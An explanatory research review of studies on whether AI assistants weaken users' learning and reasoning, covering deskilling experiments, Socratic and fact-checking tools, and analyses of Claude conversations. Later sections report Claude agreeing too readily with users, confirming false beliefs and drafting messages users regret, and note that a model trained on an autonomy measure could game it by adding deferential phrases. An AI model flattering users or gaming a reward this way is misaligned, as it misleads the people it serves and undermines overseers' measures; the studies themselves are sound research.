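Contractor and Reyes compare their result with 14 other studies of AI and learning, which show an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. This is some evidence against the idea that AI generally makes people learn less. But many studies in this field use specially designed tutors or restricted tools, so the average isn't a good guide to how an ordinary assistant affects learning.

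Liu and colleagues tested people moments after removing GPT-5, so part of the loss may have been surprise, which would wear off. But people don't make up missed practice overnight, so a test a week later might have shown the same gap. Of these experiments, only the one at Middlebury tested people again after a delay, and the benefit it found lasted a week, if only just. The finding of harm rests on tests taken within minutes.

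### From an hour to several years

Liu and colleagues worry that such losses could build up over years of daily use until they are hard to reverse. Their experiments can't show whether this happens. The loss can't keep growing by 6 points with every ten-minute session, because someone who used an assistant for fractions once a day would then be unable to solve any within two weeks. It must level off somewhere, but a single session can't show whether that would be at 6 points or at 30.

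Most of the participants were also adults who had learned fractions or programming before assistants existed. An adult who gets rusty after they stop practising may recover with an afternoon's work, but a child who has never done fractions without help has no earlier skill to recover. An experiment on adults may therefore understate the danger to children, or overstate the danger to adults.

Experience may matter among professionals too. Contractor and Reyes mention a 2026 study by David Autor and colleagues, in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. Perhaps the senior lawyers could see what was good about a draft and remember it. If so, people who already know a subject may learn more from assistants than those who most need to learn it.

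People's habits will also change over several years. Someone who embarrasses herself in a meeting because she can't explain her own report may start asking for explanations, and someone whose assistant has always been reliable may stop reading what it writes. An hour-long experiment misses both changes. It also measures one skill at a time, so it can't show what people do with the time they save. For example, a programmer who forgets the details of Trio may have used that time to learn to design better software.

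A long trial would be hard to run. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After the researchers gave stricter instructions, about 25% still did, though they only had to go without it for about an hour. The Maryland trial lasted a whole term and had the opposite problem, because hardly anyone used the assistant on offer. Few people would now agree to give up AI for a year, and even fewer would actually do it. Researchers who want to study years of use will probably have to let everyone keep an assistant and randomly vary how it behaves.

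## Experiments with assistants built to make users think

Researchers can also keep the assistant and change how it helps. The main designs are easiest to understand through one example. A woman reads that accidents fell by 30% where her town installed speed cameras, and asks an assistant whether the cameras worked.

The assistant could ask the user whether she thinks the cameras worked and why, and show its own assessment only after she answers. It could hold its assessment back for half a minute, hoping she starts thinking in the meantime. It could replace the explanation with a question: "If the town picked the spots with the most accidents last year, what would you expect to happen there this year without the cameras?" If she says she is sure the cameras worked, it could set out the best case that they didn't. Or it could give less help each time she asks about a claim like this. It would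 explain the whole check the first time, say only "look at how they chose the places" the second time, and give no hint the third time.

All of these might improve her judgement about the cameras, but many of the experiments didn't test whether they would also improve her judgement of the next claim.

### Thinking before taking advice

"Cognitive forcing functions" are design features that slow people down before they accept advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). For example, a hospital might require a doctor to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the first one.

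Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three such features in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, and a quarter of its suggestions were wrong. In some rounds people saw the suggestion and the reasons for it immediately. In others they had to choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

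When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice right away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who first had to make their own choice, wait, or click to see the advice. The second group also found the right ingredient more often (27% against 8%). But people with no AI found it 49% of the time, so the extra steps undid only part of the harm from bad advice. Over all the questions, including those where the AI was right, people did about equally well with and without the extra steps.

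People rated these features as more complex but were only slightly less keen to use them (3.6 against 3.8 on a five-point scale), a difference that could be due to chance. Later papers nevertheless often describe the features as unpopular. More worryingly, people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that asked users which design they preferred could easily pick the one that left them most exposed to the AI's errors.

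Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina tested whether people learned about nutrition, which Buçinca and colleagues had not, in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022). People who made their own choice and then saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation made better decisions but didn't learn. People who saw only the explanation, such as a note that avocados are a significant source of fat, had to work out the decision themselves, and they learned. Asking for the user's view first may therefore do little for her skill if the AI then gives her the answer. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) describes another promising design, in which the AI explains how its choice differs from the one the user would probably have made.

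Working alone first can also harden a person's opinion. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people who had a language model from the start made fewer distinct arguments than people who worked alone first, apparently because they stuck to the directions the model suggested. But the researchers suspect that working alone for a long time can make reasoning more one-sided. The woman who has just typed three reasons why the cameras worked may be less willing to consider that they didn't work.

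### Asking instead of telling

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) compared the effects of questions and explanations on 204 people judging whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. For example, the statement might be that a man caught flu after his flu jab, so the jab caused it. An ordinary explanation would be that one event following another doesn't show that the first caused the second. The questioning version would be "If one event follows another, does that show that the first caused the second?"

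People who got questions from the AI were better at spotting flawed statements than people who got explanations or no help. This is surprising because the AI was always right, so anyone who believed its explanations would have done very well. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* also reports that the questions made people more eager to check other sources. But people had the questions in front of them while they judged the statements, so the experiment measured how well they did with help. People can also catch more flawed statements by becoming more suspicious.

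Researchers have since built chatbots that hold whole conversations this way. In Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), 65 pupils at four Swiss secondary schools wrote an essay on whether AI changes what it means to learn. About half, chosen at random, used MAIKE, a Socratic chatbot that looks for weak points in the essay and asks about one of them. If a pupil has written that AI makes learning easier because it gives right answers quickly, MAIKE might ask how getting the right answer shows that someone has learned. After some discussion it helps the pupil plan a revision, but it never supplies the wording. The other pupils used a plainer chatbot that ran on the same model and also would not write for them.

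MAIKE's users spent 56% of their conversations on ideas, compared with 44% for the other chatbot's users. But only about 40% of all the pupils improved their essay scores, and Favero and colleagues don't claim that MAIKE's users improved more than the others. With about 30 pupils in each group, the study could have missed a real benefit. Both chatbots also left the writing to the pupil, so the study is weak evidence of how MAIKE compares with an ordinary assistant. Pupils who used ideas from the conversation in their revisions tended to gain more, though they may just have been more diligent.

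Other results are mixed. Favero and colleagues mention a study in which an assistant that only asked questions helped second-language writers use evidence and deal with counterarguments better than feedback from teachers and classmates did, but didn't help them state a clearer position. In another study, students who had a Socratic chatbot gained more in critical thinking than those with a general chatbot or none. By contrast, Contractor and Reyes describe a trial at the Technical University of Munich in which 275 programming students had a guided tutor, ordinary ChatGPT or no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise than the group without AI. On a supervised test without AI, the guided group scored 0.07 standard deviations below the group that had never had AI and the ChatGPT group scored 0.01 below, which amounts to no difference.

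Studies that rely on users' self-reports tend to show better results. In *LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading* (2025), people who discussed research papers with an AI as they read rated their own critical thinking higher than people who read alone did. In *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026), a small course study, some of the students' self-ratings rose, but every measure of what they could do stayed flat.

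### Showing people how they use the assistant

An assistant can also give users every answer they ask for but tell them how often they ask. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 704 British adults, who practised nine fraction problems with an assistant and then solved six alone. The assistant offered guidance at first and gave the full answer only to people who explicitly requested it. Some people got feedback between problems on how much help they had requested and what that meant for their practice. Others earned 10 points for a right answer with little or no help, but only 1 point after asking for the full answer. A further group got both the feedback and the points.

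| Group | Practice problems on which people requested the full answer | Test problems solved alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and points | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Across the four assistant groups, people who got feedback solved about 66% of the test problems, and those who didn't solved about 60%. The evidence for this difference is borderline, because the 95% confidence interval just includes no effect. The points had no measurable effect on test scores. People who could earn them used the assistant less for every kind of help, including hints, and found the work harder than people who got feedback did.

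The feedback groups did about as well as people who had never had AI, so feedback may have prevented a small loss without adding any skill. But Maier and colleagues didn't find a reliable loss among people with the plain assistant, whereas the earlier fraction experiments with GPT-5 did find one. They suggest that having to ask for the full answer discouraged people from getting it, since fewer than 40% ever asked. If so, a very mild obstacle may be enough to prevent a loss. Everyone took the test in the same session, so the trial can't show whether the feedback changed anyone's habits.

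### Althea

The most informative experiment on these designs, by Churina and colleagues, followed people for ten days. It tested Althea, a fact-checking assistant that combines a language model with web searches. The researchers gave 961 Americans a mix of true and false claims. One true claim was that Duolingo, a language-learning app, had apologised for calling J. K. Rowling "mean" in a German lesson. One false claim was that insecticide-treated mosquito nets are useless and harmful.

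One group used a guided version of Althea that let them look into who had published a claim, what professional fact-checkers had concluded, what other evidence there was, and the best arguments on each side. After each step, Althea asked what they thought. A second group read a finished verdict with its sources. A third checked claims as they normally would, without Althea, and a fourth read unrelated news. The table shows the share of claims each group judged correctly.

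| Group | Straight after | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided by Althea | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Given Althea's verdict | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Checked on their own | 73.2% | not tested | 77.1% |
| Read unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |

On the day they used it, Althea made people about 24 points more accurate than reading the news did. Ten days later, most of that advantage had gone, even on the same claims. On new claims, neither Althea group did better than people who had only read the news. This is the firmest result, because the three groups were formed at random. The margin of error rules out a benefit of more than about 5 points from the guided version.

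Guidance didn't work better than a ready-made verdict either. The guided group used more kinds of check (4.0 out of 5 on average, against 3.1), but people who had used more kinds were no more accurate ten days later. Reassuringly, confidence on the repeated claims fell along with accuracy, so people didn't go on believing they had become good fact-checkers.

However, the guided version didn't fully test the effect of withholding the answer. Churina and colleagues describe it as giving no verdict, but in their sample conversation Althea gives an interim decision and reports that a fact-checking site rated the claim true. They also write that both Althea groups received a verdict. A version that actually withheld its conclusion might have taught people more.

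The trade-off in the paper's title is between fact-checking and "metalearning", which here means learning the procedure well enough to use it alone. The people who checked claims on their own did worse than Althea's users on the day but 16 to 18 points better on new claims later. The researchers conclude that whatever help most improves accuracy now is the least likely to leave people able to check claims without it.

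This is plausible, and it fits a large body of research showing that people remember answers better when they produce them themselves. But this group was recruited later and had a higher dropout rate, which makes its lead hard to trust. When the researchers removed its best scorers to allow for the extra dropout, its average fell to between 63% and 67%, still ahead of the other groups but by a margin that could be due to chance.

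The size of the effect is also suspicious. The typical session lasted 14 minutes, which is very little time to learn a lasting skill, and the group did slightly better later without tools than it had with the web available. People took the second test online, so some who had searched the first time may have searched again. The group may also have used AI in the first session, since the instructions allowed any websites or tools and nobody recorded which ones people chose.

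Althea's users gained a lot immediately. Ten days later, they were still 8 or 9 points ahead of the news readers on the claims they had already seen, but they were no better at judging new ones. The evidence that they would have learned more by searching is much weaker. Someone who would otherwise have scrolled past the claim may lose nothing by using Althea.

### Changing a belief without building the skill

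Some conversations with AI do have lasting effects. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported an experiment in which about 2,200 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 then argued against those reasons over three exchanges. Participants' belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later.

In a follow-up study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), the effect disappeared when the AI had to persuade people without presenting evidence against their claims. This is encouraging because it means people were responding to facts and not just to a confident AI.

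But correcting a person's belief doesn't necessarily make them a better reasoner. A man who learns why steel beams can fail without melting may stop believing that explosives brought down the World Trade Center, yet be just as easily taken in by a new theory next week. The AI, rather than the man, found the evidence and worked out how it bore on his argument. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell somewhat in the original experiment, but people can doubt conspiracy theories more without getting better at telling which claims are true.

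Rani and colleagues tested the skill separately. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news pictures and headlines were real or AI-generated. In each session they judged four items alone, discussed them with a persuasive chatbot modelled on the one in the conspiracy experiment, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised accuracy on the discussed items by about 21 percentage points, but accuracy on the new items was 15 points lower in the last session than in the first.

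The experiment gives good reason to think that the conversations taught people little, though over the month 18 of the 67 participants grew more confident that the AI was teaching them. It gives much weaker reason to think that the conversations did harm. The researchers suggest that AI may "ultimately degrade" people's ability to detect misinformation, but the experiment had no group that judged the same kinds of items for a month without AI. Each session also took about 40 minutes, so people may have been tired or bored by the final items. At the start of the last session, when they were fresh, they did only 7 points worse than at the start of the first, which could be due to chance.

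People whose chatbot asked more guiding questions tended to do better on their own afterwards. Those whose chatbot played devil's advocate did worse during the conversation. But the researchers looked at about 20 such chatbot behaviors, and very few people had a chatbot that played devil's advocate, so these patterns are only ideas to test in future trials.

### Untested proposals

Several researchers would go further in showing people the case against their views. Deliu (2025), in *Cognitive Dissonance Artificial Intelligence (CD-AI)*, proposes an assistant that presents contradictory arguments and deliberately leaves the conflict unresolved. Someone who asked whether AI should have legal personhood would get a strong case for and against it, and would then be asked which one most challenged her beliefs. Hacioglu, Leva and Lee (2025), in *AI That Makes You Think*, propose an assistant that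 detects when a user is rushing and pauses to ask for her reasoning. *Questions* (2025) describes the kinds of questions a "reflection machine" could ask people who are about to act on a computer's recommendation.

These proposals have not been tested in trials. In Deliu's, two equally polished arguments can make a settled question look open. Someone who asks whether treated mosquito nets are harmful, for example, should not be left undecided. Hints that shrink over time are also largely untested in this kind of assistant. Althea's help stopped all at once, although a teacher would normally withdraw it gradually.

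### Who pays for the extra thinking

The most obvious drawback is the time these features add. Suppose a 30-second wait reduces how often people follow wrong advice from 64% to 48%, the average effect of the three features in the meal experiment. If the assistant is wrong once in four answers, the wait prevents one mistake for every 25 questions, or about 12 minutes of waiting. If it is wrong twice in 100 answers, the wait prevents one mistake for every 310 questions or so, which is more than two and a half hours of waiting. The case for slowing everyone down therefore weakens as assistants improve, unless waiting also builds a skill, which that experiment didn't test.

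Questions can be irritating too. Early users of *Critical Inker* (2026), a Socratic writing assistant, said that it helped them think for themselves but sometimes asked about things they felt they had already covered. One person who tried an early version of Althea said that it took much longer than using Google. Checking a claim alone is no easier, since many of the people interviewed about Althea gave up within five minutes when they tried it. People can also ignore help that requires work. Favero and colleagues cite records from more than 14,000 students, about half of whom made no changes after an AI gave them feedback on their writing.

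These drawbacks affect some people more than others. In the meal experiment, the forcing features mostly helped people who already enjoyed thinking hard, but everyone had to put up with them. Maier and colleagues found that people who enjoyed thinking less, or felt less sure of their ability, requested full answers more often and did worse on the test. They also cite evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker students and make them more dependent on the system. They found no sign that their own feedback worked less well for such people, perhaps because it left every answer available.

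Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a guide for designers, recommends questions like those in Danry's experiment. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and tells designers to test these measures with their actual users. In such tests, designers need to count the people who tire of the questions and leave, especially if the least confident users leave first.

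## Records of real use and surveys of users

People in experiments do tasks that researchers have picked, often for an hour or less. Outside experiments, people ask assistants about their marriages, rashes and tax returns, some of them every day. Companies keep records of these conversations, and researchers can survey users. Neither source has a comparison group, so neither can show how well the same people would reason if they had never used an assistant.

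### Conversations that could lead users astray

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that could lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really hers, or act in ways that don't fit her values. In their example, someone has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could wrongly tell her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into caring less about it, or draft a public comment that doesn't express her view.

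A transcript rarely shows a person's values or what they did afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the risk of these outcomes. A small model first discarded conversations with no obvious risk, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Risk | Rated "none" | Rated "severe" |
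|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | The assistant gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings | It confirms a delusion or makes something up |
| Value judgements that aren't the user's | It helps her clarify her own values and offers several perspectives | She systematically hands her moral judgements to it |
| Actions that don't fit her values | It helps her clarify her goals, and she decides | She hands over many decisions in different parts of her life |

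The middle column roughly describes an assistant that protects its user's autonomy. If a woman asks whether she is wrong to skip her sister's wedding, the assistant might ask what matters to her about going and describe how her absence could look to her sister. In a separate test, the researchers also gave credit for declining to judge or asking whether the user wanted a judgement. They make an exception for people in acute crisis, who need help staying safe before anyone asks about their values.

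Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a loose test on a four-level scale, since rating a severe case as moderate counts as agreement. The first model also wrongly discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, so the true rates are probably a little higher than the reported ones. Among other mistakes, a category meant for users who treat Claude as their master also included users who had told Claude to call *them* master.

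Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 with this risk. Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software, which made up roughly 40% of all conversations. The overall average is therefore a poor estimate of the risk for someone who talks to Claude mainly about relationships.

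False beliefs usually came from Claude agreeing too readily with what the user already thought, and rarely from Claude making things up. They were most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling. When the risk was to people's actions, Claude had most often written complete messages that users seemed to send unchanged. Users generally asked for Claude's judgments and messages, and few argued with them.

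Sharma and colleagues also found signs that some of these risks had led to harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users had apparently adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their values, such as by sending an ex-partner a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretting it. These figures are probably underestimates, since most people who regret a message don't go back and tell the assistant.

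None of this measures reasoning capacity. Sharma and colleagues don't count the loss of a skill as harmful unless the person needs it to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on them. If Claude correctly told the woman with the screening result that her chance of being ill was 7.5%, they would have no reason to flag the conversation, even if she couldn't do the calculation herself next time. They also looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether a man who asked for ten scripts in December was writing his own messages by March or asking for more scripts.

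### How much teaching goes on

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of teaching in real conversations. The researchers are at Stanford, but Anthropic supplied the data and ran the analysis. The study covers 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026 and reports that Claude actively taught in 67% of them. Churina and colleagues cite this result as two-thirds of interactions.

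The 67% leaves out the roughly 30% of conversations in which the user wasn't trying to learn anything. Claude taught in 117,544 conversations, so the share of all conversations is

117,544 ÷ 249,834 ≈ 47%

That is still a lot of teaching, and only 15% of it was help with academic work. But the definition is so broad that someone who asks how to descale a kettle and gets five numbered steps would probably count as having been taught. Most of the teaching (61%) mixed several methods, while 17% was mainly step-by-step instruction and 13% mainly explanation. The remaining 9% relied mainly on Socratic questioning, examples or analogies, so Claude must rarely have taught mostly by asking questions.

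The test of the labels was also weak. For each category, the researchers compared a model's labels with their own on ten conversations. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, so the researchers rewrote the model's instructions until all ten matched. Because they reused the same ten conversations, the final score doesn't show how accurately the model would label others.

Shao and colleagues also classified what users did with Claude's output. The share of users who mainly took it as it was fell from 21% in the least important tasks to 13% in the most important. Reworking it was the most common response at every level of importance. This suggests that people are more careful when more is at stake, but the researchers couldn't see what users did after the conversation ended. Reworking fell from 60% at the second-highest level to 52% at the highest, where more users just asked for explanations.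 The researchers worry that this means less checking where it matters most, though asking for an explanation can be a way of checking.

Claude taught about equally often in the 19 countries with enough data. But in countries whose governments were better prepared for AI, users more often tried to understand the output (a correlation of 0.54) and less often simply used it (−0.46). The countries also differ in wealth and schooling, and there are only 19 of them, so the cause is unclear.

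Students' conversations show a similar range. In *AI in the Wild* (2026), college students mostly asked for help with understanding or applying something and rarely with analysing it. About 20% of their messages referred to their own work. Requests for feedback on such work were much rarer in the Maryland trial. Habits may vary a lot between courses, or the two teams may have counted different things.

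Some researchers have linked such records to grades. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes an analysis by Rinja and colleagues in which students got higher grades if more of the AI's replies to them were explanations, and lower grades if they pasted in more of the assignment. But a broader model of how students sought help didn't predict grades. Good students may be more likely to ask for explanations, which could account for the link between explanations and higher grades.

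### Three surveys

Researchers can use surveys to ask about thinking that never appears in a transcript. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week to describe three tasks they had used it for. For each task, people reported whether they had done any critical thinking (yes or no) and rated their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task from 1 to 5.

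They said yes for 59% of the 936 usable examples. Each extra point of confidence in the AI went with a fall of 0.69 in the log odds of a yes, which means that the odds roughly halved:

new odds = old odds × e^(−0.69) ≈ old odds × 0.5

Suppose a worker has a 60% chance of saying yes, which is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. One more point of confidence in the AI would halve those odds to 0.75, a chance of about 43%. One more point of confidence in her own ability to do the task would instead raise her chance from 60% to about 66%.

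These are people's own accounts, and they used the term "critical thinking" loosely. One teacher who wanted a picture about washing hands noticed that it had no soap dispensers and asked for them, which counted as critical thinking. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some people also confused doing a task with less effort and thinking about it less critically. Thinking less is often sensible, for example when an assistant reliably fixes the grammar of an email.

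Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed and interviewed 666 people. More frequent users of AI tools showed weaker critical thinking, and according to Dolan (2025), in *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading*, the link was especially strong among young people. Gerlich's explanation is that AI use leads people to offload their thinking, which weakens their ability to think critically. But the same pattern would appear if people who find thinking hard offload more of it and so use AI more.

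In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students rated their agreement with statements about their use of AI and their approach to coursework. A student who used AI one standard deviation more than average scored, on average, 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection, 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on the need to understand things.

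The first of these is a very strong association for a survey, but errors in the paper make its figures hard to rely on. The confidence interval printed beside the −0.21 runs from +0.09 to +0.34, so it doesn't include the estimate, and some other intervals have the same problem. Choudhuri and colleagues also describe a "cognitive debt cycle", in which using AI weakens students' habits and makes them need it more. They questioned each student once, so they couldn't observe a cycle, and they acknowledge that they are reporting associations.

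### Do people think less because they rely more?

People who think less may simply rely more on AI. Suppose 100 students like to puzzle things out and 100 don't, and that 20 of the first group and 60 of the second use AI every day. Then 20 of the 80 daily users (25%) like puzzling things out, compared with 80 of the other 120 students (67%). A survey would show this gap even if AI hadn't changed any of the students.

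Some evidence supports this explanation. In the fraction trial by Maier and colleagues, people who already got less enjoyment from thinking before the trial asked for the full answer more often. Lee and colleagues found that workers who generally reflect more on their work were more likely to report critical thinking when they used AI. But general trust in AI made no difference once the researchers accounted for workers' confidence in it for the particular task. That suggests the same worker may think hard about one task and hardly at all about another, which a fixed difference between kinds of people wouldn't explain.

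Both explanations could be partly right. The experiments that took an assistant away showed that people can lose out on practice within minutes, but they tested fractions and coding, not a lasting habit of reflection. A better survey would question the same students every few months to see whether a rise in AI use comes before or after a fall in reflection. Even then, a hard term or depression could cause both changes.

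### What users seem to want

In practice, people mostly want information and finished work from AI assistants. Surveys cited by Churina and colleagues found that half of American adults use an AI chatbot and that the most common use is searching for information. In an Economic Index report, Anthropic (2025) found that the share of Claude conversations in which people handed over a complete task rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Better models probably explain some of this rise, because people have less reason to work through a task with an assistant that gets it right the first time.

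Few people mention learning as a goal at work. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 13 of the 319 respondents gave developing their skills as a reason for thinking critically about AI's output, while 44 said they didn't have time to. One of the 44 was a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job. But one of the 13 went through every correction ChatGPT made to an important email, and said his later emails needed fewer.

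Users of the one sec app show that what people choose in a hurry isn't always what they want overall. A request for a finished answer is good evidence of what the user wants now, but much weaker evidence of whether she would like the assistant to teach her on other days.

Use of study modes should be more informative, because people have to choose them and put up with the extra work. The most useful figure would be how many of the people who try one still use it a month later, outside exam season. Total numbers are harder to interpret. If 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users turned on study mode, a company could present those 12 million people as huge demand, while a critic could say the other 99% had rejected it, though many of them may never have noticed the menu or had anything to study.

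Asking people whether they want an assistant to challenge them has a different problem, because they can say yes without giving up any time or effort. A better question would mention the drawback, such as spending two extra minutes on each answer. A company could learn more by offering a random sample of users a setting that makes the assistant challenge them, explaining what it does, and seeing who keeps it on.

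### Why a thumbs-up isn't enough

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. For each of the three risks, conversations where the risk was moderate or severe got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

Users who showed signs of having adopted a false belief gave more favourable ratings than average. Ratings were well below average where there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs, largely because those signs included expressions of regret. Users who have been convinced of a falsehood don't know that anything went wrong, so they can't mark the advice down for it.

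Ratings given immediately after a response also miss its later effects. A man might ask an assistant for a message to his ex-wife, give it a thumbs up and send it, then regret sending it the next morning. The data would still record his approval. He also can't compare the message with the one he would have written himself. Similarly, a rating given right after a lesson misses any later benefit.

These results don't prove that users prefer conversations because they are risky. Most users never rate anything, and those who do may be unusual. They may also have liked something else about the conversation, such as its warmth or the length of the replies. Sharma and colleagues say the ratings may partly reflect a real and lasting wish to defer, and someone who has thought about it is entitled to defer.

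Ratings matter more when developers train on them. Developers often build a preference model, which predicts which of two replies people would prefer, and then reward the assistant for replies that score well. This can lead the assistant to consistently give replies that only a slight majority prefers. Suppose 55 out of 100 people prefer a confident verdict on a girlfriend's silence, and 45 prefer the suggestion to ask her. An assistant that always gives the more popular reply will give all 100 the verdict.

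Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's own preference models on 360 invented conversations designed to lead an assistant to take over. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. When the preference model chose the best reply from larger and larger sets, the share of chosen replies that took over barely changed. This is more reassuring than the thumbs data, because the preference model didn't favour replies that took over. But it didn't select against them either, even though it had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

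Developers could ask some users a week later whether they sent the message and whether they would want the same kind of help again. That would reveal the man's regret, but many people wouldn't reply, and those who had come to believe something false would still be satisfied. Developers also need to check whether users' beliefs are true and test what users can do alone. Sharma and colleagues suggest training on longer-term outcomes and having assistants check in with users periodically.

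An assistant trained directly on a measure of autonomy could learn to add deferential phrases while still telling people what to do. The model that graded replies in the preference test sometimes judged identical advice differently depending only on whether the assistant had added a phrase such as "but you know best".
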